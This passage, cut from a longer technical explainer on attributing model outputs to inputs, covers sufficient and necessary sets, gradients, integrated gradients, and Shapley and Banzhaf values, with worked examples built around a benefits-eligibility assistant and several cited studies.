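|v(all inputs except S) − v(no inputs)| ≤ ε.

They then look for the set, up to a chosen size, that minimises

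α × (distance from sufficiency) + (1 − α) × (distance from necessity),

where the two distances are the left-hand sides of the two inequalities and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If the total is 0.05 and α is one half, neither distance can be more than 0.1.

For the benefits assistant, {C} is necessary but not sufficient, and its total is α. {A, C} has a total of 0 because A and C together produce the answer and B alone does not. {B, C} also has a total of 0. If we allow two passages, the method returns the record and one copy of the rule, but the formula does not determine which copy.

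The choice of α, the weight between necessity and sufficiency, can change which inputs count as most important. On Californian census data with ten inputs, Bharti and colleagues found that the best set of three kept changing as they shifted this weight from necessity to sufficiency. In their image experiments, sufficient sets often left out regions that necessary sets included.

They also prove that a sufficient set and a necessary set must share at least one input under two conditions:

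1. ε is less than half the distance between the original output and the baseline output;
2. at least one of the two sets still passes its test whatever inputs we add to it.

To see why, suppose the original output is 0.9, the baseline is 0.5 and ε is 0.1. Suppose also that a sufficient set stays sufficient as we add to it. If a necessary set had nothing in common with it, removing the necessary set would leave the sufficient set in place, so the output would be at least 0.8. But removing a necessary set must bring the output down to 0.6 or less, so the two sets must overlap. The argument is similar if instead the necessary set stays necessary as we add to it.

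The second condition is easy to break with text. Suppose a prompt contains a full statement of the applicant's case, a note saying that the rule has been repealed, and a correction saying that the note is wrong. The statement alone gives the same answer as the whole prompt, "eligible", so it is ε-sufficient. Removing the correction changes the answer to "not eligible", so the correction is ε-necessary. The two sets do not overlap, which is possible because adding the note to the statement changes the answer. Under the strict definition, the statement would therefore not be sufficient.

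### Which sufficient set?

The benefits example has two minimal sufficient sets, but real models can have many more. Ignatiev and colleagues trained models on six public datasets and listed every minimal sufficient set for every case. The average ranged from 1.8 sets per case for a lending dataset to 59.2 for a German credit dataset. An explanation that reports one of 59 sets can be correct and still omit inputs that appear in many of the others.

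The sufficient set we find may depend on the order in which we test the inputs. A simple search starts with all the inputs and drops each one in turn if the rest remain sufficient. If we try to drop A first, we end up with {B, C}. If we try B first, we end up with {A, C}. Whether the explanation mentions A then depends on that order rather than on anything about the assistant.

One response is to prefer the smallest set. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) distinguishes a minimal sufficient set, which is no longer sufficient if any input is dropped, from a minimum-size set, which has as few inputs as any sufficient set. Arenas and colleagues give a model with four inputs whose minimal sufficient sets are {x₁, x₂} and {x₁, x₃, x₄}, and only the first has the minimum size. Size doesn't decide between {A, C} and {B, C}, however, because each has two inputs. Another response is to accept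 any minimal sufficient set. *Procedure without Judgment* (2026), which tests whether small language models can find such sets, counts an answer as exact if it matches any of them, so two exact answers can name different inputs.

A third response is to combine the sets into scores, and *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) proposes three ways to do this. The simplest approach is to count the share of minimal sufficient sets that contain each input. That gives 1 for C and 1/2 each for A and B, the same as their degrees of responsibility in the previous section. But this leaves us with a ranking again, which doesn't show that A is only useful together with C.

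Finding the smallest sufficient set is also hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) shows that the problem is NP-hard even for decision trees, which people usually consider easy to interpret, so no fast method exists for all cases unless P = NP. The problem is harder still for neural networks, and approximating the answer does not necessarily help. *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons* (2025) proves that it is hard even to guarantee a set within a factor of roughly √n of the smallest, where n is the number of inputs.

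Bassan and colleagues find that some of these problems become easier when the explanation covers a whole dataset. Averaged over many cases, adding inputs to a set never makes it less sufficient, so dropping inputs one by one gives a minimal set. For a single output, adding inputs can make a set less sufficient, as it could with Ben's loan, and finding a minimal set is NP-hard for neural networks.

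These results describe the worst case. Even on the German credit data, Ignatiev and colleagues needed less than 17 seconds per case, on average, to list every minimal set. But their models were small collections of decision trees, which a program could analyse with logic. With a language model, researchers can usually test only a sample of prompts.

### Enough, given what?

If we treat the applicant's record as a fixed part of the prompt, then A is sufficient by itself, and so is B. We called neither sufficient only because we allowed the record to be missing. Whether an input is sufficient therefore depends on which inputs we allow to vary, even when the assistant stays the same.

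Sufficiency also depends on what the other inputs may change to. {A, C} is sufficient if we can only delete B, but it might not be if we could replace B with a notice that the rule has been repealed. If sufficiency must literally hold whatever the other inputs are, probably no passage given to a language model is sufficient, because some other text could nearly always change the answer. So claims of sufficiency, like claims of necessity, need to specify the alternatives.

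Watson and colleagues make this explicit by including in their definition the "context", meaning the distribution of cases under test. In their example, a model wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. Anchors returned "read" and "movie" as sufficient, with a precision of 94%. But when Watson and colleagues replaced "forget" with "plate", the label became negative. By the duality, any strictly sufficient set must therefore include "forget". Anchors had left it out because it varied the words differently.

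Pearl's probabilities also depend on the context. In the table of 100 prompts, half contained B, and the PN of A was 0.5. If 90% had contained B, the PN would have been 0.1, even with the same assistant following the same rule.

Some limits on what may vary are sensible. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) points out that a method that ignores dependencies between inputs can give "the applicant is a woman" and "the applicant is pregnant" as separate explanations of a decision. If only women can be pregnant, the second is redundant, because a decision that holds for all women also holds for pregnant women.

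Urbaniak and colleagues object that Pearl's probabilities give Alice's credit about as much responsibility as her gender, even though her bank never checked her credit. They propose a score that combines necessity and sufficiency and averages over many choices of which intermediate facts to hold fixed. Her credit scores higher than her gender when they hold nothing fixed, but her gender scores higher when they include choices that hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check.

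## What does a gradient say about an input's importance?

The tests of necessity and sufficiency both replace some inputs and look at the new output. A gradient involves no replacement. It measures local sensitivity, which is how fast the output changes when one input changes very slightly and the others stay as they are:

∂f/∂xᵢ = the limit of [f(x with xᵢ + h in place of xᵢ) − f(x)] / h as h shrinks to 0.

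Suppose a credit model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 70%, and the gradient for income is 0.2 percentage points per £1,000. An extra £100 of income would then raise the estimate by about 0.02 percentage points. We can't infer from the gradient how much removing the income field would lower the estimate, because the gradient may be different at lower incomes. The size of a gradient also depends on the units. The same gradient is a thousand times smaller when measured per pound, so comparing it with the gradient for years in a job makes little sense unless we first put the two on a common scale.

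Gradients are appealing partly because they are quick to compute. Leave-one-out scores take a separate run for every passage, but a single backward pass, which works through the network's calculation in reverse, gives the gradients for every input at once. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.027 seconds for one such pass, compared with 0.069 seconds for the model to process the prompt. The backward pass requires access to the model's weights, which commercial services usually withhold.

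### Flat stretches and fast ripples

A gradient of zero can hide a large effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, yet replacing x with 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. This is called saturation, and it resembles overdetermination in that x is larger than it needs to be, but no second input could have produced the output instead.

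Saturation is common when a model is confident. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, computed gradients for ten images of a handwritten zero, five that a network classified with high confidence and five with low confidence. The gradients for the high-confidence images were close to zero across the whole image. Something similar happens in language models, where the next word's probability p rises with its raw score (its "logit") at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.001 when p is 0.999. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, avoid this problem by explaining the logit instead of the probability, but they acknowledge that their method then misses anything that works by lowering the scores of rival words.

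The opposite failure is a large gradient with almost no effect behind it. Take

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

at x₂ = 0. The gradient is 1 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, so x₂ seems ten times as important. But a sine never leaves the range from −1 to 1, so no change to x₂, however large, can move the output by more than 0.01. The output does rise steeply at x₂ = 0, but only for about a thousandth of a unit.

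SmoothGrad, one of the methods that *GrAInS* (2025) compares, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages their gradients. With a typical noise of 0.01, the ripples cancel out, so the average gradient is almost zero for x₂ and still 1 for x₁. SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation, because the points near x = 2 are all on the flat stretch too.

### No effect at a point, near it or anywhere

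Raskutti and colleagues separate three claims that we might make when we call an input irrelevant to a model's output:

- Pointwise: the gradient for the input is zero at the actual values.
- Local: within some region around the actual values, changing the input never changes the output.
- Global: changing the input never changes the output, whatever the values of the other inputs.

Global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, but the converses are false. If f(x) = x², the input is irrelevant only pointwise at x = 0, since the gradient is 0 but any change in x changes the output. In the saturation example, x is locally but not globally irrelevant at 2, because the output stays the same until x falls below 1.

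The benefits model discussed earlier has a special rule for applicants over 80. Making an 85-year-old applicant a month or even a year younger doesn't change the model's output, so age is locally irrelevant, although it may have decided the outcome. An auditor who took the zero gradient to mean that the model had ignored age would be wrong. Replacing an input is guaranteed to have no effect, whatever the baseline, only if the input is globally irrelevant, and a gradient at one point can't establish global irrelevance.

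An input can have a nonzero gradient even if replacing it with 0 doesn't change the output. If f(x) = x(1 − x), the gradient at x = 1 is −1, but replacing x with 0 leaves the output at 0.

### Gradient times input

If the gradient stayed the same all the way from the baseline bᵢ to the actual value xᵢ, then replacing xᵢ by bᵢ would lower the output by exactly

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ.

The gradient times the input is a linear estimate of the leave-one-out effect when the baseline is zero, so it is closer to a measure of necessity than of sensitivity. The gradient and this product can rank inputs differently even in a very simple model. If f = 3x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 4, the gradients are 3 and 2, but the products are 3 and 8. The output is more sensitive to x₁, but setting x₂ to zero would change it more. Sundararajan and colleagues note that people who work with linear models inspect these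 products when they debug a prediction.

The estimate is exact for linear models. It is also exact for the model that multiplies two inputs when both are 1, and it gives each input a score of 1. In the saturation example, the input is 2 and the gradient is 0, so the estimate is 2 × 0 = 0, but the true effect is 1.

Researchers can check how accurate the estimate is by making the replacements. Most of the recent checks test components inside a network rather than its inputs. They compare the effects measured by activation patching with estimates calculated from the gradient, a method known as "attribution patching". In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.006 between the two for one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, an early language model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) made the comparison for two models that control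 robots and found correlations of 0.946 and 0.089, so a good result on one model is weak evidence about another.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace the error mainly to curvature, which is how fast the gradient itself changes. For a single number that changes by δ, the leading part of the error is

½ f″(x) δ².

They divide this by the estimate to get a warning score. When the score is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate. Most of the relevant curvature comes from the rest of the network. In their tests, it was almost unrelated to the component's own curvature, which earlier corrections had used. Their correction reduced the error by up to 82% on a model with 8 billion parameters. But our saturated function has no curvature at x = 2 either, so a correction calculated only at that point would leave the estimate at zero, and we have to calculate the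 gradient elsewhere.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline b to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

In the saturation example, the line runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1. This matches the true effect of removing x because the line crosses the stretch where the output was rising. The scores for all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(b), a property called completeness. In practice, a program estimates the average by sampling the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line. On the confidently classified digits, where both the gradient and gradient times input vanished, integrated gradients still highlighted parts of the image.

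The repair makes the score depend explicitly on a baseline. If we start the line at x = 1.5 instead of 0, the output is 1 at both ends and the score for x is 0.

Integrated gradients also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline, x₁ is always the smaller number, so it gets all the credit and x₂ gets none. But setting x₂ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so x₂ passes even the stricter but-for test. An input can therefore be necessary and still have an integrated gradient of zero.

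The original argument for the straight line was that it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It restores a version of the result by also requiring that the scores stay the same when an input's units change.

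To apply any of this to the benefits assistant, we have to imagine that each passage has a dial running from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). Writing a, b and c for the settings of the dials, here are two ways to fill in the values between:

- Version 1: output = c × (a + b − ab)
- Version 2: output = c × min(a + b, 1)

Both match the original table for all eight sets of passages.

| Passage | Gradient (both versions) | Integrated gradients, version 1 | Integrated gradients, version 2 |
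|---|---|---|---|
| A (the rule) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| B (the second copy) | 0 | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| C (the record) | 1 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

With all three dials at 1, the gradients equal the leave-one-out effects, and the two copies of the rule score zero. Integrated gradients gives the copies some credit because each still makes a difference early on the line, where neither is fully present. For version 1, the integrated gradients scores are also the passages' Shapley values. Integrated gradients can distinguish the two versions, which no method that only adds or removes whole passages could do, because its scores depend on how the assistant responds to partly present passages.

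### Small steps between words

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Researchers take gradients with respect to these vectors because, unlike words, vectors can be changed by small amounts. This gives each token a list of gradients, which researchers need to combine into one score. Liu and colleagues use the length of the gradient vector. They prove that, to a first approximation, this length is proportional to the largest change that any nudge of a given small size to the token's vector could cause.

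A large gradient at "approved" shows that some tiny shift in the word's vector would change the output, but the shifted vector usually doesn't belong to any word. Replacing "approved" with "rejected", or any other word, changes the vector by much more, so the gradient doesn't show whether that would change the output too.

Most of the path used by integrated gradients lies in this empty space. The usual baseline for text is a vector of zeros, which Sundararajan and colleagues concede is not a valid input. They defend it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector naturally represents no importance. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists three alternatives: the mask token's vector, the padding token's vector and the average of all the word vectors.

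Liu and colleagues examined the gradients along the path from a zero baseline to the input in a small Llama model that had predicted the word "liberal" to describe someone. The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", earlier in the text, while integrated gradients gave far more weight to the opening words. Near the baseline, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few tokens, which these models tend to attend to regardless of content. Those gradients dominated the average along the path.

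Experiments give conflicting results on how much this matters. Jantsch and colleagues tested attribution methods on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. They tested necessity by blanking out the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the probability of the right answer fell. They then tested sufficiency by keeping only those words and measuring how much of that probability remained. The table gives the combined scores, where higher is better.

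| Method | Questions about a passage | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 61.61 | 11.12 |

Here the plain gradient did no better than chance, and integrated gradients did much better. *GrAInS* also found integrated gradients more reliable than plain gradients or SmoothGrad. But when Liu and colleagues ran a removal test on six smaller models, the plain gradient did far better than chance, and integrated gradients clearly beat gradient times input in only one of twelve comparisons. That lead disappeared when they replaced words with a padding vector instead of zeros. Using zeros may have favored integrated gradients, since zeros were also its baseline.

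The conflict may arise because Liu and colleagues score a word by the length of its integrated-gradient vector. This discards the signs, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. But the studies also used different models and texts, and neither isolates the cause.

### When sensitivity is the right question

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) objects that local sensitivity does not match the size of change people have in mind. This seems right if the question is why a bank refused a loan or which passage led to a wrong answer. But small changes matter when applicants may misstate their income by 1%, or an attacker may alter an image too slightly for anyone to notice. If we care about small changes, a gradient of zero at x = 2 is the correct answer in the saturation example, because small errors in x are harmless.

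Even so, the error must be small enough for the gradient to estimate its effect accurately. In the example with the ripples, multiplying the gradient of 10 by an error of 0.1 in x₂ gives an estimated output change of 1, a hundred times the largest change possible.

Raskutti and colleagues also interpret individual fairness, the principle that a model should treat similar people similarly, in terms of local sensitivity to a protected attribute. That suits age better than a field with only two values, which can't change by a small amount, so we have to compare the two outputs directly. Robustness in language models has the same limitation. A typing error or a change of wording replaces whole tokens, so we test whether it changes the answer by running the altered prompt.

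## What does a Shapley value measure, and how is it related to the other definitions?

The effect alone measures the change from adding a passage to an empty prompt, and the leave-one-out effect measures the change from adding it to a prompt that already contains all the others. For the benefits assistant, passage A (a copy of the rule) scores zero on both, even though adding it to the applicant's record changes the answer to "eligible". The Shapley value averages the change over all the orders in which we could add the inputs, so it includes cases where only some of the other inputs are present.

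The Shapley value comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley published a formula for dividing what a group of players earns together, based on how much each player adds to every smaller group. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the inputs as the players and the value function v as their earnings.

### Averaging over orders

Three passages can arrive in six orders.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
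|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, A, B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In each order, the credit goes to the passage that changes the answer to "eligible" when it is added. C gets the credit unless it comes first, and A gets it only if C comes first and A second. The passage about parking would never get credit, so the Shapley value, unlike the leave-one-out effect, distinguishes a redundant passage from an irrelevant one.

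With more inputs, it is easier to group the orders by which inputs come before i:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of inputs, |S| is the size of S, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the fraction is the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i in a random order. For three passages, this probability is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both of the other passages, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. Passage A changes the answer only when S = {C}, so its Shapley value is 1/6 × 1 = 1/6.

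An input comes first in 1/n of the orders and last in 1/n, so its effect alone and its leave-one-out effect each have a weight of 1/n in the Shapley value. With two inputs, the Shapley value is the average of these two effects. With 20 inputs, the two effects together have a tenth of the weight, and the rest goes to the effects of adding the input to sets of intermediate size.

An exact calculation needs all 2ⁿ values of v, which Sarpong and Commey consider generally infeasible for more than 20 inputs. Programs can instead draw orders at random and average the results. The estimate is right on average, and quadrupling the number of orders halves its typical error.

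A popular program called KernelSHAP instead looks for one number per input such that the sums of these numbers best match v across the sets of inputs. It requires an exact match for the empty set and the full set, and among the others it gives more weight to very small and very large sets. If it uses every set, the best numbers are the Shapley values. For the benefits assistant they are again 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, but the match is imperfect. The scores for A and C add up to 5/6, although those two passages produce the full output of 1, and the scores for A and B add up to 1/3, although those two produce 0. Shapley values summarize v, but we cannot recover v from them.

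### Four conditions

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(all inputs) − v(no inputs).
- Symmetry: two inputs get the same score if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Dummy: an input gets zero if adding it never changes v.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each input's score is the sum of its scores for those two.

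The effect alone and the leave-one-out effect also satisfy symmetry, dummy and additivity, but not efficiency. The case for preferring a Shapley value to either therefore depends largely on whether the scores need to add up to the total effect of all the inputs together.

Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm that buys goods abroad. Its spending is the quantity times the foreign price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, an increase of 86.

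| | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect alone | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
| Shapley value | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |
| Leave-one-out effect | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |

Sun and Sundararajan get the figures in the bottom row by multiplying each factor's gradient at the final values by the change in that factor. This gives the exact leave-one-out effects because spending is proportional to each factor. To divide the increase among the department that controls the quantity, the department that negotiates the price, and the currency market, the firm needs shares that add up to 86. But if it only wants to know how much less it would have spent at the old price, the answer is the leave-one-out effect of 82.5, and the sum of the row doesn't matter.

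### Splitting the output into interactions

The sums differ because of interactions. An interaction is the part of the output that depends on a combination of inputs and on no smaller combination. To find the interaction for a set S, we take v(S) and subtract v(no inputs) and the parts that belong to smaller sets within S:

m(S) = v(S) − v(no inputs) − Σ m(T), summed over the non-empty sets T that are smaller than S and contained in it.

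For the benefits assistant, no passage has an effect alone, so m is 0 for each single passage. It is also 0 for {A, B}, since two copies of the rule without a record achieve nothing. The rest are

- m({A, C}) = 1,
- m({B, C}) = 1,
- m({A, B, C}) = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

The −1 interaction corrects for double counting. The pair A and C is worth 1, and so is the pair B and C, but all three passages together are still worth only 1 because A and B are copies.

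Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, use this split to show exactly how the scores differ. The effect alone is v(i only) − v(no inputs), so it includes no interactions. Removing an input from the full set removes every interaction it belongs to, so the leave-one-out effect counts each of them in full. The Shapley value counts an equal share of each. This is because, as we add inputs one by one, an interaction appears only when its last member arrives, and in a random order each member is equally likely to be last. In symbols, with each sum covering all the sets S that contain i,

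- effect alone = m(i),
- Shapley value = Σ m(S)/|S|,
- leave-one-out effect = Σ m(S).

A belongs to a two-member interaction of +1 and a three-member interaction of −1. Its effect alone is therefore 0, its Shapley value is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and its leave-one-out effect is 1 − 1 = 0. C belongs to both two-member interactions of +1 and to the same three-member interaction of −1, so its effect alone is 0, its Shapley value is 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3, and its leave-one-out effect is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

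The split also explains why only one formula can meet Shapley's four conditions. If v consists of a single interaction, the dummy condition gives zero to every input outside it, and symmetry and efficiency require its value to be divided equally among the inputs in it. Any other v is a sum of interactions, so additivity determines each input's contribution there too.

### Four scores for the same passages

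The Banzhaf index is closely related to the Shapley value, but it averages over all sets of the other inputs, weighted equally, instead of over orders. Passage A changes the answer when we add it to {C}, but not when we add it to the empty set, {B} or {B, C}, so its index is 1/4. C changes the answer when we add it to any set except the empty set, so its index is 3/4.

| Passage | Effect alone | Banzhaf index | Shapley value | Leave-one-out effect |
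|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the rule) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| B (the second copy) | 0 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 |
| C (the record) | 0 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Sum | 0 | 5/4 | 1 | 1 |

The example of the firm shows that the leave-one-out effects add up to 1 only by coincidence. The table also shows that a Shapley value need not lie between the effect alone and the leave-one-out effect. For A, both effects are zero but the Shapley value is not. The effect alone ignores A's interactions, whereas the leave-one-out effect counts them in full and they cancel out.

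None of these scores ranks a copy of the rule above the record, though the effect alone puts all three passages level. With other models, the order can reverse. Suppose that

f = 0.3x₁ + x₂x₃x₄,

where every input is 1 and every baseline is 0. The first input takes part in no interactions, so it scores 0.3 on all four measures. The second input has an effect alone of 0, a Banzhaf index of 1/4, a Shapley value of 1/3 and a leave-one-out effect of 1. The effect alone and the Banzhaf index therefore rank x₁ above x₂, while the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect rank x₂ above x₁. The model, the baseline and the output are the same throughout, and the calculations are exact, so the disagreement comes entirely from the definitions.

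Even the sign of an input's importance score can depend on the definition. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and asked how positive it was, on a scale from −1 to 1. The model's score was 0.81, compared with a baseline of 0.54. The word "but" had a negative effect alone, but a positive Shapley value and a positive leave-one-out effect. It also had strong positive interactions with "bad" and with "enjoyable". This makes sense, because "but" can soften a criticism only if the sentence contains one. Whether "but" raises or lowers the score therefore depends on which other words are present when we add it.

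The same researchers found a similar contrast in a model of Californian house prices, this time measuring how much each input contributed to the variation in predictions across the dataset. Median income had almost no effect alone but a strong effect when the other inputs were present, mainly because it interacted with latitude and longitude. Latitude and longitude also interacted negatively with each other, which the researchers interpret as redundancy.

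### What if each input is present with some probability?

The game theorist Guillermo Owen found a way to obtain all four scores from one calculation. As *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) describes it, we include each input other than i independently with probability t, then calculate the average change in v from adding i. That paper and the later *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* both use this method to estimate Shapley values.

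Adding A changes the answer only if C is present and B is absent, which has a probability of t(1 − t). Adding C changes it unless both copies of the rule are absent, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − t)² = 2t − t². The formula in *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the same expressions. Each choice of t then gives one of the scores:

- t = 0 gives the effect alone (0 for A and 0 for C);
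- t = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf index (1/4 and 3/4);
- t = 1 gives the leave-one-out effect (0 and 1);
- averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley value (1/6 and 2/3).

This also explains the match with integrated gradients in the previous section. Suppose that passages A, B and C are present with probabilities a, b and c. The average output is

ac + bc − abc,

which has one term for each interaction. It is also Version 1 of the assistant with dials, so we can read each dial as the probability that its passage is present. The gradient for A is c − bc, and the gradient for C is a + b − ab. Along the straight line where all three dials equal t, these become t − t² and 2t − t², the same expressions as before. Averaging them from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for A and 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for C.

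Version 2 of the assistant, c × min(a + b, 1), has the same Shapley values as Version 1 but different integrated gradients. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree for every pair of starting and final values only if the model is the sum of a multilinear function and functions of single inputs. A multilinear function is a polynomial in which no input is raised to a power above one. Version 1 is multilinear, but Version 2 does not meet the condition because it takes a minimum over a sum of two inputs.

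### When do the scores agree?

If v has no interactions, the effect alone, the Banzhaf index, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out effect are all equal. Suppose a credit score starts at 500 and rises by 20 points for the applicant's income and 10 for their savings. All four measures give 20 for income and 10 for savings. Integrated gradients gives the same scores because it satisfies additivity and dummy, and its scores add up to the change in the output. Sun and Sundararajan show that any method with these properties must give those scores for a model without interactions.

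Even without interactions, the plain gradient can differ from the other measures, because it reflects only local sensitivity, which can be zero for a saturated input.

Two of the scores can agree even when an input interacts with others. For example, A takes part in two interactions, but its effect alone and its leave-one-out effect are both zero.

Even when a model has no interactions, v can have them, and the scores can then differ. Suppose a model adds two inputs, both equal to 1, whose averages are 0. With a fixed baseline of 0, every score is 1 for each input. Now suppose that the inputs are correlated, so that when one is 1 the other averages 0.9, and that we draw replacement values conditional on the inputs we keep. Keeping either input alone then gives an average output of 1.9. Each input's effect alone is 1.9, its leave-one-out effect is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1, and its Shapley value is 1.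 This way of removing inputs introduces an interaction of −1.8 into v, because each input carries information about the other.

Fumagalli and colleagues saw the same pattern in an experiment with four inputs, one of which had no influence on the true outcome. When the correlations between the inputs were 0.9 and the replacement values preserved them, all four inputs had similarly high effects alone, including the irrelevant one. The leave-one-out effects were small because the remaining three inputs could substitute for the missing one. With a fixed baseline, the correlations did not affect the scores.

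### Shapley values and sufficiency

An input's effect alone is related to its sufficiency, and its leave-one-out effect is related to its necessity, but they aren't the same measures. The effect alone measures how far an input moves the output from the baseline, whereas sufficiency concerns whether the output stays at its original value. In the earlier credit example, the model's output was 80% and its baseline was 50%. If income alone raises the output to 70%, it has a large effect alone but is not sufficient.

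An input can also be sufficient by itself but have a small effect alone. The lender's model from earlier approves anyone with a job or a guarantor. Ben has a guarantor but no job. As long as he keeps the guarantor, the model approves him whatever else we change, so the guarantor is sufficient by itself. But if we draw all his details at random, the model still approves him 91% of the time, so the guarantor's effect alone is only 0.09.

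The leave-one-out effect can also mislead when v is an average, because increases and decreases can cancel out to zero even if every replacement changes the output.

Watson and colleagues prove a more exact connection for models with two possible outputs. In their proof, v(S) is the probability that the output stays the same when we keep the inputs in S and draw the rest at random, which is also their definition of the probability of sufficiency for S. The Shapley value of an input is therefore the average amount by which adding it raises a set's probability of sufficiency.

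For Ben, the four values are

- v(nothing) = 0.91,
- v(no job) = 0.10,
- v(guarantor) = 1,
- v(both) = 1.

Adding the guarantor first raises the probability by 0.09, and adding it after "no job" raises it by 0.90, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.495. Adding "no job" first lowers the probability by 0.81, and adding it after the guarantor changes nothing, so its Shapley value is −0.405. The scores add up to 0.09. They correctly show that the guarantor helped Ben and having no job counted against him, but neither shows that the guarantor was enough by itself.

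Nor do the inputs with the highest Shapley values always form the most sufficient set. Take a model that outputs

0.6 × max(x₁, x₂) + 0.2x₃,

with every input at 1 and every baseline at 0. The Shapley values are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Keeping the two inputs with the highest scores gives an output of 0.6, whereas keeping x₁ and x₃ gives the full 0.8. The two highest scores belong to inputs that duplicate each other.

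Watson and colleagues tested this on models that assess credit risk and detect spam. For each size from one to nine inputs, they compared the inputs ranked highest by SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley methods, with the best set of that size found by their own program, LENS. At every size, the LENS sets were more likely on average to preserve the output. LENS has an advantage because it searches for sets with exactly this property, but the gap still shows that picking the inputs with the highest Shapley values is a poor substitute for searching for sufficient sets.

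### Sufficiency and necessity in a game with two players

A result in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* brings in necessity as well. Bharti and colleagues divide the inputs into a set S and the rest, and treat each group as a single player. A group's payoff is minus the distance between the original output and the output when we keep only that group. Let D be the distance between the original output and the baseline output. The Shapley value of S is then at least

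D − ½ × (distance from sufficiency) − ½ × (distance from necessity),

where the distances are the ones from the method that searches for sets that are both sufficient and necessary.

With two players, the Shapley value of S is the average of two gains. When we add S to an empty input, the distance from the original output falls from D to the distance from sufficiency. When we add S to the rest of the inputs, the gain is the distance between the original output and the output without S. The output without S differs from the baseline output by the distance from necessity, so this second gain is at least D minus the distance from necessity. Averaging the two gains gives the bound.

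A set that is close to being both sufficient and necessary must therefore have a high Shapley value in this game. For the benefits assistant, {A, C} has a distance of zero from both sufficiency and necessity, so it gets all the credit against {B}. This doesn't determine the scores of A and C in the original three-player game, where they add up to only 5/6. {B, C} would also get all the credit in a separate game against {A}.

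The theorem states the bound for any weighting of sufficiency and necessity, but the proof uses equal weights, and the bound can fail with others. Suppose the record is a fixed part of the prompt and the two players, A and B, are copies of the rule. Either copy is enough, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. A's distance from sufficiency is 0 and its distance from necessity is 1. With equal weights, the bound is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2, which equals A's Shapley value. If we put all the weight on sufficiency, the bound is 1, twice A's Shapley value.

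## Can a Shapley value misstate what the model relied on?

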